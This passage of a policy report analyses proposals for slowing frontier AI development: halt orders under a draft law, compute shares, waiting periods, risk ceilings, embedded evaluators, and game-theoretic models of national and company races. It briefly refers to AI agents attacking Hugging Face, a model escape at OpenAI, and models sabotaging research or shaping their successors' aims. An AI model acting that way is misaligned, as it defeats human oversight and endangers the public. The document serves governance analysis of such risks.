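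The same disagreement reached the Senate, where Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune planned a bill that Semafor considered the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. According to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, the bill was put on hold by disagreements with Anthropic, which had objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to halt models.

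Simple arithmetic shows why no single level of certainty suits every case. If an order costs *C* and would prevent a harm of size *H*, it is worth issuing when the probability of that harm is greater than

*C* / *H*.

Suppose a 45-day suspension costs the developer and its customers $200 million. It is worthwhile if it prevents a $1 billion loss that is more than 20% likely, or a $100 billion loss that is more than 0.2% likely. If the law required harm to be more likely than not, officials could not order the suspension in either case until the probability passed 50%. But officials can easily exaggerate *H*, and a large enough *H* would make the formula justify almost any order. The formula also omits the damage that a wrongful order does to public trust. A sensible law would therefore let officials act on modest evidence for a short time, and require more of them as the restriction continues.

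The FRONTIER Act roughly follows this pattern. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, while a final order needs a written finding and can be reviewed in court. The bill defines imminent risk as "present or impending". Taken literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now, but the harm could still be months away. A cautious Secretary or a skeptical judge might read the definition more strictly.

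The main weakness of this compromise is that for the first 45 days, a developer can challenge an order in court only on constitutional grounds. That period is more than twice as long as Fable 5 was offline, so an administration acting in bad faith could do as much damage as in June. However, it would have to state its reasons, notify Congress within three days and let the developer see the evidence at a hearing, and it could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. The bill would also bar federal officials from using other laws to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. They might try to avoid this limit by giving a different reason, such as the fear of foreign military use that Lutnick cited in June.

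The bill is much weaker earlier in development. Verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If they judged that the benefits did not, they could only recommend corrections, unless the danger was imminent. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it was responding and 30 days to report to the government.

The bill would let the attorney general ask a court to make a large developer follow its own safety framework. A promise in the framework to pause at a certain capability threshold would then be enforceable. But most frameworks are vague about pauses, and enforcement would give companies a new reason to keep them vague. The bill would also require the Commerce Department to set minimum standards for frameworks within 180 days, and those standards could require firmer commitments. Without such commitments, a developer could fall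 months behind on safety work and officials would have no grounds to slow it down.

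## Two proposals to set a slower pace by law

The bills in Congress would let officials stop a model after someone has found a danger in it, while a standing speed rule would slow every frontier developer whether or not anyone has found one. Two proposals from the second half of 2026 rely partly on such rules. One comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, and the other from Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

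Both proposals followed an open letter from late July, in which employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They wanted the government to prepare for a slowdown but did not ask it to start one. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories, while Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, gives 1,134.

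Many supporters want something milder than a pause. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles per hour, at least until someone can turn the engine off. In this version, AI could keep improving at roughly its present speed, and the rule would only prevent a sudden acceleration.

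About a week after the letter, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) set out four options in *How to pace the US frontier*, written for the AI Futures Project: a temporary pause, fixed shares of computing power, a rule that only older models may do AI research, and a ceiling on risk. They had spent most of a week on the ideas and call them tentative. The government would start with the simplest option and move to harder ones as it learned how to run them, but it would choose either the fixed shares or the rule on older models, not both.

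### A temporary pause

A pause would temporarily bar companies from improving the capabilities of frontier models, including models they use only internally. The government could enforce this by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Inspectors would then only need to check whether any chips were doing something else. Lifland and colleagues see the pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready, and might skip it if catastrophic capabilities still seem far away.

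Read strictly, that rule would also stop most safety experiments, because they need chips too. A pause in this form could therefore waste much of the time it gained. Exempting safety work would solve the problem, but inspectors would then have to judge which experiments qualified.

A company might evade the pause by renting chips through another firm. It could also obey the rule but recover some of the lost progress by having its researchers design experiments during the pause and run them all when it ended.

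### Fixed shares of computing power

The second option lets research continue with much less computing power. Companies would have to devote, for example, at least 70% of their computing power to outside customers and at least 25% to safety work that they publish, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including work on more capable models.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips. The starting figures below are invented.

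| Use | Chips before the rule | Chips under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 40,000 | 70,000 |
| Safety work | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Everything else, mainly capability research and training | 55,000 | 5,000 |

The computing power for capability work falls to one eleventh. Progress would probably fall by less, because researchers would drop their least useful experiments first. If progress were proportional to the square root of computing power, it would slow to about 30% of its former speed. Nobody knows the true relationship, which is one reason Lifland and colleagues want the government to measure capabilities and adjust the shares. They suggest a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some private tests that developers can't train for.

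The shares would also need adjusting because they do not limit a company's total chips. If the company doubled its chips every year, its 5% would grow back to 55,000 chips in about three and a half years.

Outside auditors with extensive internal access would check how the company used its chips. The company would publish all code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions, so the auditors would not have to decide whether each project really improved safety. Rivals could read any capability research done there, so the company would gain little from it, and outsiders would notice the worst violations.

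Because the remaining share is so small, a little cheating would have a large effect. Misclassifying 5,000 chips' worth of capability work would let the company double its capability research while changing the reported shares by only five percentage points. The company could do this by exploiting the exceptions to publication. It could also count a friendly startup as an outside customer, let the startup use the model for AI research, and buy back the results.

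Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that technical ambiguities in such accounting can create loopholes. They want standards that limit gaming without discouraging companies from reducing risk. For example, monitoring uses a lot of computing power, and if auditors counted that against the last 5%, a company would have a reason to monitor less.

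The rule would also affect companies unequally. A company with many customers could easily fill the 70%, but one that mainly does research would have to cut its prices or leave chips idle.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a conditional slowdown. If automated AI research crosses a threshold set in advance, the government would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to serving customers, developing new applications or doing safety work. This avoids slowing anyone before the threshold is crossed, but it works only if someone notices when that happens.

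### Older models for AI research

The government could limit which models companies use for AI research instead of limiting chips. Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Companies could then offer a new model to customers right away, but could not immediately use it to help build its successor. At METR's November growth rate, the best time horizons grow more than fivefold in nine months, so the permitted models would be much weaker than the best ones available.

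The delay would also give people time to study a model before it could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. An auditor could check whether a developer follows the rule by looking at records of which models the research staff use, if they can tell AI research from ordinary programming.

The main difficulty is deciding when training ends, as a reader of the AI Futures Project post points out. Developers often continue refining a model long after training its base. If the nine months ran from the end of base training, a company could take an old base, improve it greatly with recent reinforcement learning, and use it immediately. OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 with almost no change in pretraining loss suggests how much such refinement could achieve. If every later change restarted the clock, a safety fix would take the model out of use for another nine months,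 and companies would avoid making fixes. A workable rule would have to exempt small repairs and define which repairs count as small.

The same reader worries that capabilities would build up without feedback on how the models behave in real use. Customers would provide some of that feedback, but a model may behave differently when it runs experiments on its own successor. Companies would need to test the model in isolation on this kind of work before the nine months were over.

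### A ceiling on risk

Lifland and colleagues think that a legal limit on risk would be the best option if the government could run it well. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's models, and the government would forbid any risk above a set maximum. They give the example of keeping existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction, below 1% per month.

This would slow only companies near the limit. A company with strong evidence of safety could go faster. Companies would also have a reason to agree on safer algorithms, even if those were ten times less efficient. A careless company would have to slow down or improve its safeguards.

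The example limit is looser than it may sound. A constant risk of 1% a month adds up to

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%

over a year. If the limit applied separately to four companies, and all of them stayed at it with independent risks, the yearly total would be about 38%. A government would probably want a much lower ceiling, but assessors would then have to tell apart risks that are smaller still.

Nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe that precisely. Two honest assessors could easily differ by a factor of ten, enough to determine whether the company may continue. A company that chose its own assessor would look for one likely to give a low estimate, and could withhold bad results to lower the estimate further. Assessors would also have to judge which uses of a model count as AI research. Lifland and colleagues accept that this subjectivity makes the option easier for an incompetent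 or hostile government to misuse. They would introduce it last, after more preparation.

### Embedded evaluators and Amodei's September essay

In September, Amodei (2026) called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved group of models would do. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with similar faults could take over the whole internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

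The essay proposes three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common safety standards and limits on speed within democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies.

These embedded evaluators, from an organization such as METR, would check whether staff kept to safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. This could have helped at OpenAI, where the training records contained warning signs that staff noticed only after the attack.

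Evaluators could also shorten detection delay. In the earlier comparison of laws, officials might not hear of a danger found on day 10 until day 13 or day 25. An evaluator who saw the same evidence could tell them at once. But the law would have to require this, because an evaluator who reports only to the company leaves the government no better informed.

Another AI Futures Project reader also notes that a company giving voluntary access can cooperate while findings are harmless, then restrict access once an evaluation threatens its training. Even a cooperative developer limits what outsiders can use, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment show. Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors have a legal right of access that banks can't withdraw.

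### The five principles of November

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for frontier developers. It has five elements, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describe in more detail:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses a frontier model whenever it starts training the model or using it internally. It also discloses serious incidents.
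2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties test for biological, hacking, loss-of-control and national security dangers. The government can block internal training as well as release.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Companies must admit them by law.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Reuters, which Parekh cites, gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days.
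5. **Capability thresholds.** A qualified agency blocks the training or deployment of a model whose safety and security have not kept up with its capabilities.

A risk assessment at the start of training would inform officials when they have the most options, but it would only be a forecast. A second assessment at the start of internal use could draw on real tests and would come weeks or months before release.

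In September, Amodei considered either capability thresholds or a limit on the share of computing power used for capability research. By November he preferred thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. A company that solved its safety problems could proceed under thresholds, whereas a fixed limit on computing power would still hold it back. But how well thresholds work depends on the quality of the tests used to apply them.

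Parekh thinks the thresholds and the power to block training together come close to requiring a license to train. An agency could stop a run even without an imminent catastrophe. This goes well beyond Anthropic's draft bill, which requires an imminent risk. The essay is only an outline, so Anthropic's position will remain uncertain until the company backs a bill that includes the stronger power.

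Amodei wants the government to follow a defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions such as those Anthropic complained about in June. He would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas and keep companies liable for harm even if they comply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points. State laws and liability would give people some protection if the federal agency proved too lenient.

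### How much a waiting period slows development

During the wait, the company can continue its research with the previous model, so a 90-day wait does not delay the next model by 90 days. Suppose the new model would make research *a* times as fast as the old one does. In *w* days, the old model helps complete work that would take *w*/*a* days with the new one. The delay is therefore

*w*(1 − 1/*a*).

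| Waiting period | New model makes research 1.3 times as fast | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3 days lost | 7 days | 13 days |
| 60 days | 14 days | 30 days | 54 days |
| 90 days | 21 days | 45 days | 81 days |

The rule slows a developer only a little when a new model is slightly better at research, and much more when the model would cause a sudden acceleration. No official has to predict which will happen, because the slowdown adjusts automatically. This makes a waiting period well suited to the jump that Eth described.

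The restriction is otherwise fairly mild. If a company needed 120 days of research for each new model and every model doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait would stretch the 120 days to 165, slowing the company to 73% of its normal speed. A 14-day wait would slow it to 94%. The real effect would be smaller, because training runs take weeks whichever model is used to plan them.

A company could avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as a significant gain in capability. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait, so that small gains would add up and eventually trigger another wait. They would also have to decide whether a developer may use the new model for safety research during the wait. Allowing this would make good use of the time, but methods that help a model supervise experiments safely may also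 help it run them faster.

### Anthropic's own restrictions

Anthropic has voluntarily begun a weaker version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though safety and security work may continue. The wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants for everyone. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both acknowledge that slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, which helps explain why Anthropic's own wait is shorter.

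Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next models from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that the company will use it to protect the models' weights and improve their alignment, or how well their behavior matches what people intend. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no incident caused the delay.

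The most useful part of Anthropic's delay is its timing. Anthropic stopped before training the model that worried it, whereas OpenAI paused after an attack and an escape. Better security also helps most before there are any weights to steal. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the delay could continue "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Only Anthropic decides whether it is satisfied, just as only OpenAI decides whether its conditions for resuming are met.

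At the same time, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers for detecting misuse improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as letting safety and security keep up with development. The pause protects the public from misuse but doesn't stop employees from using the models inside the company. After the 14 days, employees can also use the models to improve the next generation.

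Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from teams that improve capabilities to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. This may slow the company more than the 14-day wait does. It also lets the company finish more safety work in a given time, so it lowers the *S* of the time budget as well as the speed of development.

Parekh notes that Amodei calls the measures experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic had abandoned an earlier promise to pause, so outsiders have some reason to discount another voluntary rule. Embedded evaluators could at least report whether the company follows the new rule.

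### OpenAI's statement of the same day

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Downes (2026), writing under the same title, quotes its two principles: "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence may become, and a requirement to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

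The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a form of the pretraining loss that its chief scientist had published a week earlier. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

That is a sensible place for a limit, since a developer that can't monitor its models will also struggle to notice any other danger. But the statement sets no numerical threshold and includes no test of whether monitoring still works. Constantin adds that it does not specify who would check the companies or what would happen to one that broke the rules. Downes reads it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

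Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future, and they think every frontier company should make the same commitment. A public commitment gives employees and customers something to hold the company to, but it would hardly restrain an unsafe developer, which could decline to sign or interpret it loosely. Under Amodei's proposal, an agency could stop that developer's training run.

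### How each rule defines a safe pace

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith treats risk evaluation and capability restraint as separate factors in safe development. Some proposals restrain companies first and use evaluation only for later adjustments, while others allow restraint only after an evaluation.

| Rule | Safe pace | What someone must detect |
|---|---|---|
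| Temporary pause | No capability gains for now | Nothing during the pause, but officials must choose when it starts and ends |
| Compute split | The speed possible with 5% of computing power | How companies use their chips |
| Nine-month rule | The speed possible with older research models | Which models do AI research |
| Risk ceiling | Any speed that keeps estimated risk below a limit | The danger itself, continuously |
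| 60 to 90 day wait | Research with each major new model starts after a delay | Whether a model is significantly more capable |
| Amodei's thresholds | Capability grows no faster than matching safeguards | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards |
| OpenAI's limits | Capability stays within limits that people can oversee | Capability and the loss of effective monitoring |

The definitions based on safeguards come closest to what "safe pace" has meant so far in this report. They also share the problems of capability tests. If nobody tested for a danger, an agency would not notice when it crossed the threshold, and an assessor would leave it out of the risk estimate.

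A compute split or a waiting period takes effect before anyone has found a danger. In the time budget, the rule already slows the developer at *d* = 0. If six months of development and eight months of safety work remain, slowing the developer to three quarters of its original speed would be enough. The 90-day wait in the example would slow it to 73%, which is just sufficient.

The compute split, at about 30%, would stretch those six months to 20, a delay of 14 months when two would be enough. If the safety work needed 30 months, even the split would be too fast. A fixed rule can't be correct in both cases, because it doesn't depend on how much safety work remains.

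Combining the two kinds of rule would probably work better than either alone. A short waiting period could apply to every frontier developer, and an agency could add a stricter limit when tests or incidents revealed a specific danger. Finding the danger late would then matter less, because the developer would have been moving more slowly in the meantime. Amodei's five principles have roughly this structure, though the AI Futures Project's longer waits would leave a larger margin for missed dangers.

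### When to start

Slowing too early has drawbacks, and some of the time it gains may be of little use. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people seriously. Studying them to solve today's problems would have been like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. By September 2026, he thought researchers could use an extra year or two very productively because current models show both how to build AI well and how it can go wrong.

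This is a strong argument against a pause in 2023, but it could also justify waiting forever, since the next model will always be more informative than the current one. The case for starting now depends on how dangerous the next model might be.

Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* reports that Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety and improved performance by 97%. Two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar time, five to seven days. One project does not show that AI can run a whole research program. But Constantin also reports that Anthropic recently announced it had reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. If a conditional rule like IFP's used a similar threshold, it might already apply to at least one company.

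The earlier illustrations give a rough idea of how much a mistimed rule matters. If a rule starts a year too early, the developer loses a little over eight months of progress that year under the compute split, with development at 30% of normal speed, and just over three months under the 90-day wait. If the rule starts a year too late, the developer has already completed twelve months of development, twice the whole margin in the time-budget example. This favors starting a mild rule early and waiting for stronger evidence before imposing a severe one.

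A law also takes time to write. Lifland and colleagues believe that the US government could already require a slowdown with little preparation. One reader objected that no existing statute explicitly mentions training runs or shares of computing power, and that courts would resist stretching emergency powers to cover them. The reader estimated that writing a rule takes 12 to 24 months, and that the whole process from a new bill to an enforceable rule takes four to six years.

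Another reader answered that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, and that officials had already restricted Anthropic and OpenAI without a dedicated law. Both readers have a point. The Fable 5 order shows that the government can impose a blunt stop quickly, though perhaps not lawfully, but it could not find auditors on short notice who know how to classify the work of 100,000 chips. Congress can also set shorter deadlines than usual, as the FRONTIER Act would.

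Much of the preparation for a slowdown would be useful even if nobody ordered one. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests that companies disclose more about the science and general capabilities of their models, as they did until a few years ago. A government could also train auditors and agree on definitions of AI research and the end of training. This preparation is close to what the employees requested in July and would cost little compared with even a few weeks of unnecessary delay.

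### Self-interest, concentrated power and lost benefits

Critics doubted Anthropic's motives before it announced any restrictions. When the company suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not believe the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition for profit can make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead benefits from rules that keep its rivals from catching up.

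The November restrictions are some evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic gave up time in a close race. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares jumped on the news, and Parekh puts the early gain at about 8%. Perhaps investors thought the restrictions made another government shutdown less likely. If so, Anthropic may have sacrificed less than it seemed to.

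A company's motives for proposing a law matter less if the law also binds that company. A 90-day wait would slow Anthropic's research too, possibly more than a rival's if Anthropic's new models improved research the most. Karpf mainly objects to letting the industry regulate itself, which supports having someone else set the limits. Lawmakers should still check the details for hidden advantages, such as a compute split that favors a company with many customers.

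Concentrated power is a harder problem. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman, replying to Amodei in September, warned against concentrating AI in a few hands while supporting independent auditors and shared standards. A slowdown could cause such concentration if it restricted releases but not internal use. Anthropic's employees can currently use models that the public can't. Reserving a minimum share of computing power for customers would help only partly, since a company could keep its newest model for itself and serve customers an older one.

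One reader of the AI Futures Project's post feared giving officials more power over the economy and doubted that they would use it to benefit the public. The secret framework and the Fable 5 order make that fear reasonable. A compute split or a nine-month rule leaves officials less discretion than a risk ceiling does, because a company can calculate in advance what either rule allows. Amodei's thresholds would need published tests and a quick appeal to give similar protection.

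The benefits lost to a slowdown can be as serious as the dangers. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If a slowdown delayed a cure by six months, some patients would die whom the cure would have saved. But much of the medical benefit depends on trials, hospitals and the use of existing models, which the proposals would not restrict. In the example, the compute split would even make more of today's AI available, because 70,000 chips would serve customers instead of 40,000. Slowing capability research would harm patients most where only a more capable model could find the cure.

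## Slowing one country's developers while a rival abroad continues

A US law on waiting periods or computing power would not bind developers in China. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) states the resulting objection in its title. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies carry on, the dangerous system may still be built, possibly by a less careful developer. Anthropic accepts part of this objection, and has argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for China to catch up. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* maintains that the race can't slow. It quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful pause would need leading labs in several countries to stop and to be able to check on each other.

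The usual reply is that followers learn from the leader, so slowing the leader slows them too. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China is four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. They think much of China's progress comes from algorithms discovered in America and from distillation of American models. They add that US companies can't yet keep out a determined foreign state. A company that races ahead may therefore have its best model stolen soon after finishing it, and might end up with a larger lead if it slowed down to improve its security.

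An order against a single unsafe developer puts less of the American lead at risk than an industry-wide rule, because the other American companies keep going and the leading ones are close to each other in capability. The objection that a slowdown helps a foreign rival applies mainly to rules that slow all of them.

### A model of a leader and a follower

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a model of two countries that can be used to test both arguments. The model measures capability on an index from 0, when AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leading country takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1 and covers the second half of the index in the last three months.

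Each country divides its chips among serving customers, capability research and safety research. The leader's stock of chips doubles every six months. Better models speed up capability research, so progress accelerates. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. Using a powerful model carries a risk of catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI every month. Moving to a stronger model, whose properties nobody knows yet, adds to that risk.

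In the equations, some letters have different meanings from those in earlier formulas. The leader's capability *F* grows at the rate

d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) · (*xK*)^ε.

Here *K* is the stock of chips, *x* is the share used for capability research, and φ(*F*) is how productive research is with a model of capability *F*. This productivity rises tenfold from start to finish. Gan sets ε at one half, so four times as many chips only double the pace.

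Safety knowledge *S* grows at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = σ · *y*(*s*),

where *s* is the share of chips used for safety research, σ is the knowledge gained per month at the usual share of 5%, and *y* measures how much faster a larger share makes the learning. Four times the share makes it 1.5 times as fast.

The hazard, or the risk of catastrophe per month, is

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) · d*F*/d*t*] · e^(−*S*).

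The first term in the brackets is the danger of having the model, and the second is the danger of advancing. Safety knowledge reduces both, and a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later stage by 64%. If the hazard adds up to *H* over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Gan sets this probability at 75% for a leader that advances at full speed and has no rival, taking the figure from a worked example by Lifland and colleagues.

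The follower's capability *B* grows at the rate

d*B*/d*t* = *a* · e^(γ*t*) · φ(*B*)/φ(0) + δ · (*F* − *B*).

The first term is the follower's own research, which speeds up as it gets more chips and better models. The second is diffusion, which is everything the follower learns from the leader. Diffusion closes a fraction δ of the gap each month and stops once the follower catches up.

### A year to catch a halted leader

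In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that halts. For this to happen, diffusion must close 10.6% of the gap each month and account for 81% of the follower's progress at the start. As the gap narrows, there is less left to copy, and the follower has to close the last part of it mostly through its own slower research.

A simpler version, in which the follower's own research has a constant speed, gives the catch-up time as

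ln(1 + *u*) / δ,

where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts. With a catch-up time of 12 months, the share of progress that must come from diffusion depends heavily on the follower's current lag.

| Follower's lag | Share of its progress from diffusion |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 94% |
| 6 months | 80% |
| 8 months | 58% |

Gan calculated these percentages by working out how much copying is implied by two estimates from Lifland and colleagues, the lag and the year of catch-up time, so they are not evidence that Chinese developers copy. If a follower six months behind relied entirely on its own research, it would catch up in six months. The effect described in the reply to the objection would therefore add about six months, if the estimates are right.

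Other evidence is limited. The Chinese model Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests of the bypass, but much weaker models did too, so the result is weak evidence about the lag on harder work. Similar test results also don't show whether a developer distilled a model or trained it independently.

Within its assumptions, the model supports a limited halt. If both countries race, the probability of a catastrophe somewhere is 80%. If the leader pauses for 12 months and moves its research chips to safety work, the probability falls to 29%. The two- to seven-month postponements in the earlier time-budget example would all fit within that year. But a country can use its lead only once, and a government that acts late needs a longer postponement.

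A leader that is overtaken can also regain the lead. If the leader waits 36 months while the follower continues, the follower passes it but then has no one to copy, and the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability and date. The leader restarts with 64 times as many chips as it had at the beginning and finishes first, in month 39.6.

That result is not entirely reassuring, because the leader goes through the whole dangerous period in under four months. Lifland and colleagues warn that chips left out of capability research during a long pause are "dry tinder" for a very fast takeoff afterwards. Temporarily losing the lead could also matter if the follower can use its advantage before either country finishes.

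### Racing among domestic companies

A government might hope its companies would slow down enough on their own. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the same equations to three identical companies in one country. As in the earlier race model, a prize rewards speed, but here arriving early only improves a company's chance of winning.

Each of the three companies bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds for them all, but keeps all the benefit of arriving sooner. It accepts another month of delay only if that lowers the total hazard *H* by at least 0.083. If the companies decided together, they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0025. Most of the difference comes from competition for the prize.

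| | Time to finish | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| One rule for all, with at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |
| One rule for all, chosen to maximize their joint payoff | 69 months | 6% |

If only one company adopts the slowest pace, the other two reduce the share of their chips used for capability research from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, achieving only 27% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. This is a further reason to doubt voluntary restraint, but it counts less strongly against an order that slows one careless company, because the companies in Gan's model are equally dangerous and slowing one leaves two others that are just as dangerous.

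Required safety work has a similar weakness. If every company had to use 25% of its chips for safety, up from 5%, the companies would race harder, and the risk would fall only to 54%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord, which requires audits but does not limit speed, to leave the race as fast as before. Gan does not model how well the audits would work.

The slowest option, the 69-month pace, fails when there is a foreign rival, because companies initially use so few chips for research that the rival overtakes them after about 14 months. To stay ahead until the end, they must use at least 0.85% of their chips for capability research. With safety work at its usual 5%, the best constant share for capability research is 2.5%, which gives a global risk of 57%. Without a rival, the same companies could have reduced the risk to 6%.

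Gan also finds that companies would slow down if they all published their capability research immediately, because none could get ahead by moving faster. But the foreign follower could also read the publications and would need less time to catch up. A government would have to choose between slowing the race at home and preserving the country's lead over its rival.

### Rules that lower risk at home and raise it worldwide

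When the leader is considered alone, a monthly ceiling on risk lowers its probability of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and allowing only older models to do AI research lowers it to 68%. Both rules are of kinds that Lifland and colleagues proposed, and both raise the global probability of catastrophe when a follower is racing.

| Rule for the leading country | Global risk if the first country to finish ends the danger | Part that comes from the follower | Global risk if the follower's danger continues |
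|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 13% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 47% | 99% |
| Older models for AI research | 87% | 36% | 97% |
| 5% of chips for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 31% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 10% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all chips serving customers | 71% | 18% | 96% |

This is because the rules cause delay at different stages. In the example, three quarters of the danger at full speed lies in the second half of the capability index. A risk ceiling slows the leader little at first but a lot near the end, when the hazard per month is high. An older-model rule also has more effect as models improve. Either rule gives the follower time to catch up, which leaves two very capable programs, one of which does only half the usual safety learning. Fixed shares of computing power spread the delay over the whole period, so the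 follower spends less time at the most dangerous stage.

Lifland and colleagues prefer to delay development late, because slowing down is most useful when the danger is greatest and advanced models can help with safety research. They would probably be right if every developer were under the same rule, but Gan's result suggests that delaying late can be the wrong choice for one country acting alone.

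However, the reversal depends on the assumption, made in the table's second column, that the first country to finish ends the danger from both programs, perhaps by using its AI defensively. Under that assumption, the late delay prolongs both dangers. If the follower's program instead stays dangerous until it also finishes, the older-model rule slightly lowers the global risk and the ceiling leaves it about the same. The advantage of the other rules also shrinks, because the leader's caution does little to reduce the danger from a careless program elsewhere.

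Sharing safety research reduces the risk when the leader pauses and the follower continues. If the follower learned as much about safety each month as the leader normally does, the risk after a 12-month pause by the leader would fall from 94% to 62%. If the follower instead kept its slower safety program but adopted half of what the leader learned, the risk would fall to 47%. A government that slows its own developers therefore has good reason to publish their safety findings abroad, as long as the findings don't also reveal how to build stronger models.

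The table also matters for how to write a pause, because the strict version, in which every chip serves customers, gives up most of the benefit. Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no chips, so the loss could be larger if the true share is smaller.

A leader can also gain time by making copying harder. Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, roughly what chip export limits might do, adds 1.3 months. Both figures depend on the assumption that diffusion is so important, and Gan does not estimate what either measure would cost or whether it would work.

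### The response window

If both countries pause, neither loses its position, but each has to worry that the other is secretly continuing. The response window is the time a country has to discover a secret advance and still respond before the rival overtakes it. Gan calculates it as the time the follower needs to catch up minus the implementation delay, the time the leader needs to restart after learning of the breach.

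The window shrinks even if both countries fully comply. Neither side's models improve, so the gap between them stays the same, but both continue to install chips. After 24 months, each country has 16 times as many chips and can do research about four times as fast. A secret program launched at that point catches up in 5.7 months, compared with 12 months for one launched at the start.

To find out when an agreement stops being worthwhile, Gan assigns each government a payoff for every outcome. Pausing together is worth 2.5, racing 1.0, and waiting while the rival advances 0.6. A secret advance that goes unanswered is worth 3.2, so each government is tempted to cheat. If inspectors catch it in time, the other side restarts and the cheater gets only the 1.0 from racing. Cheating stops paying when the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%, because

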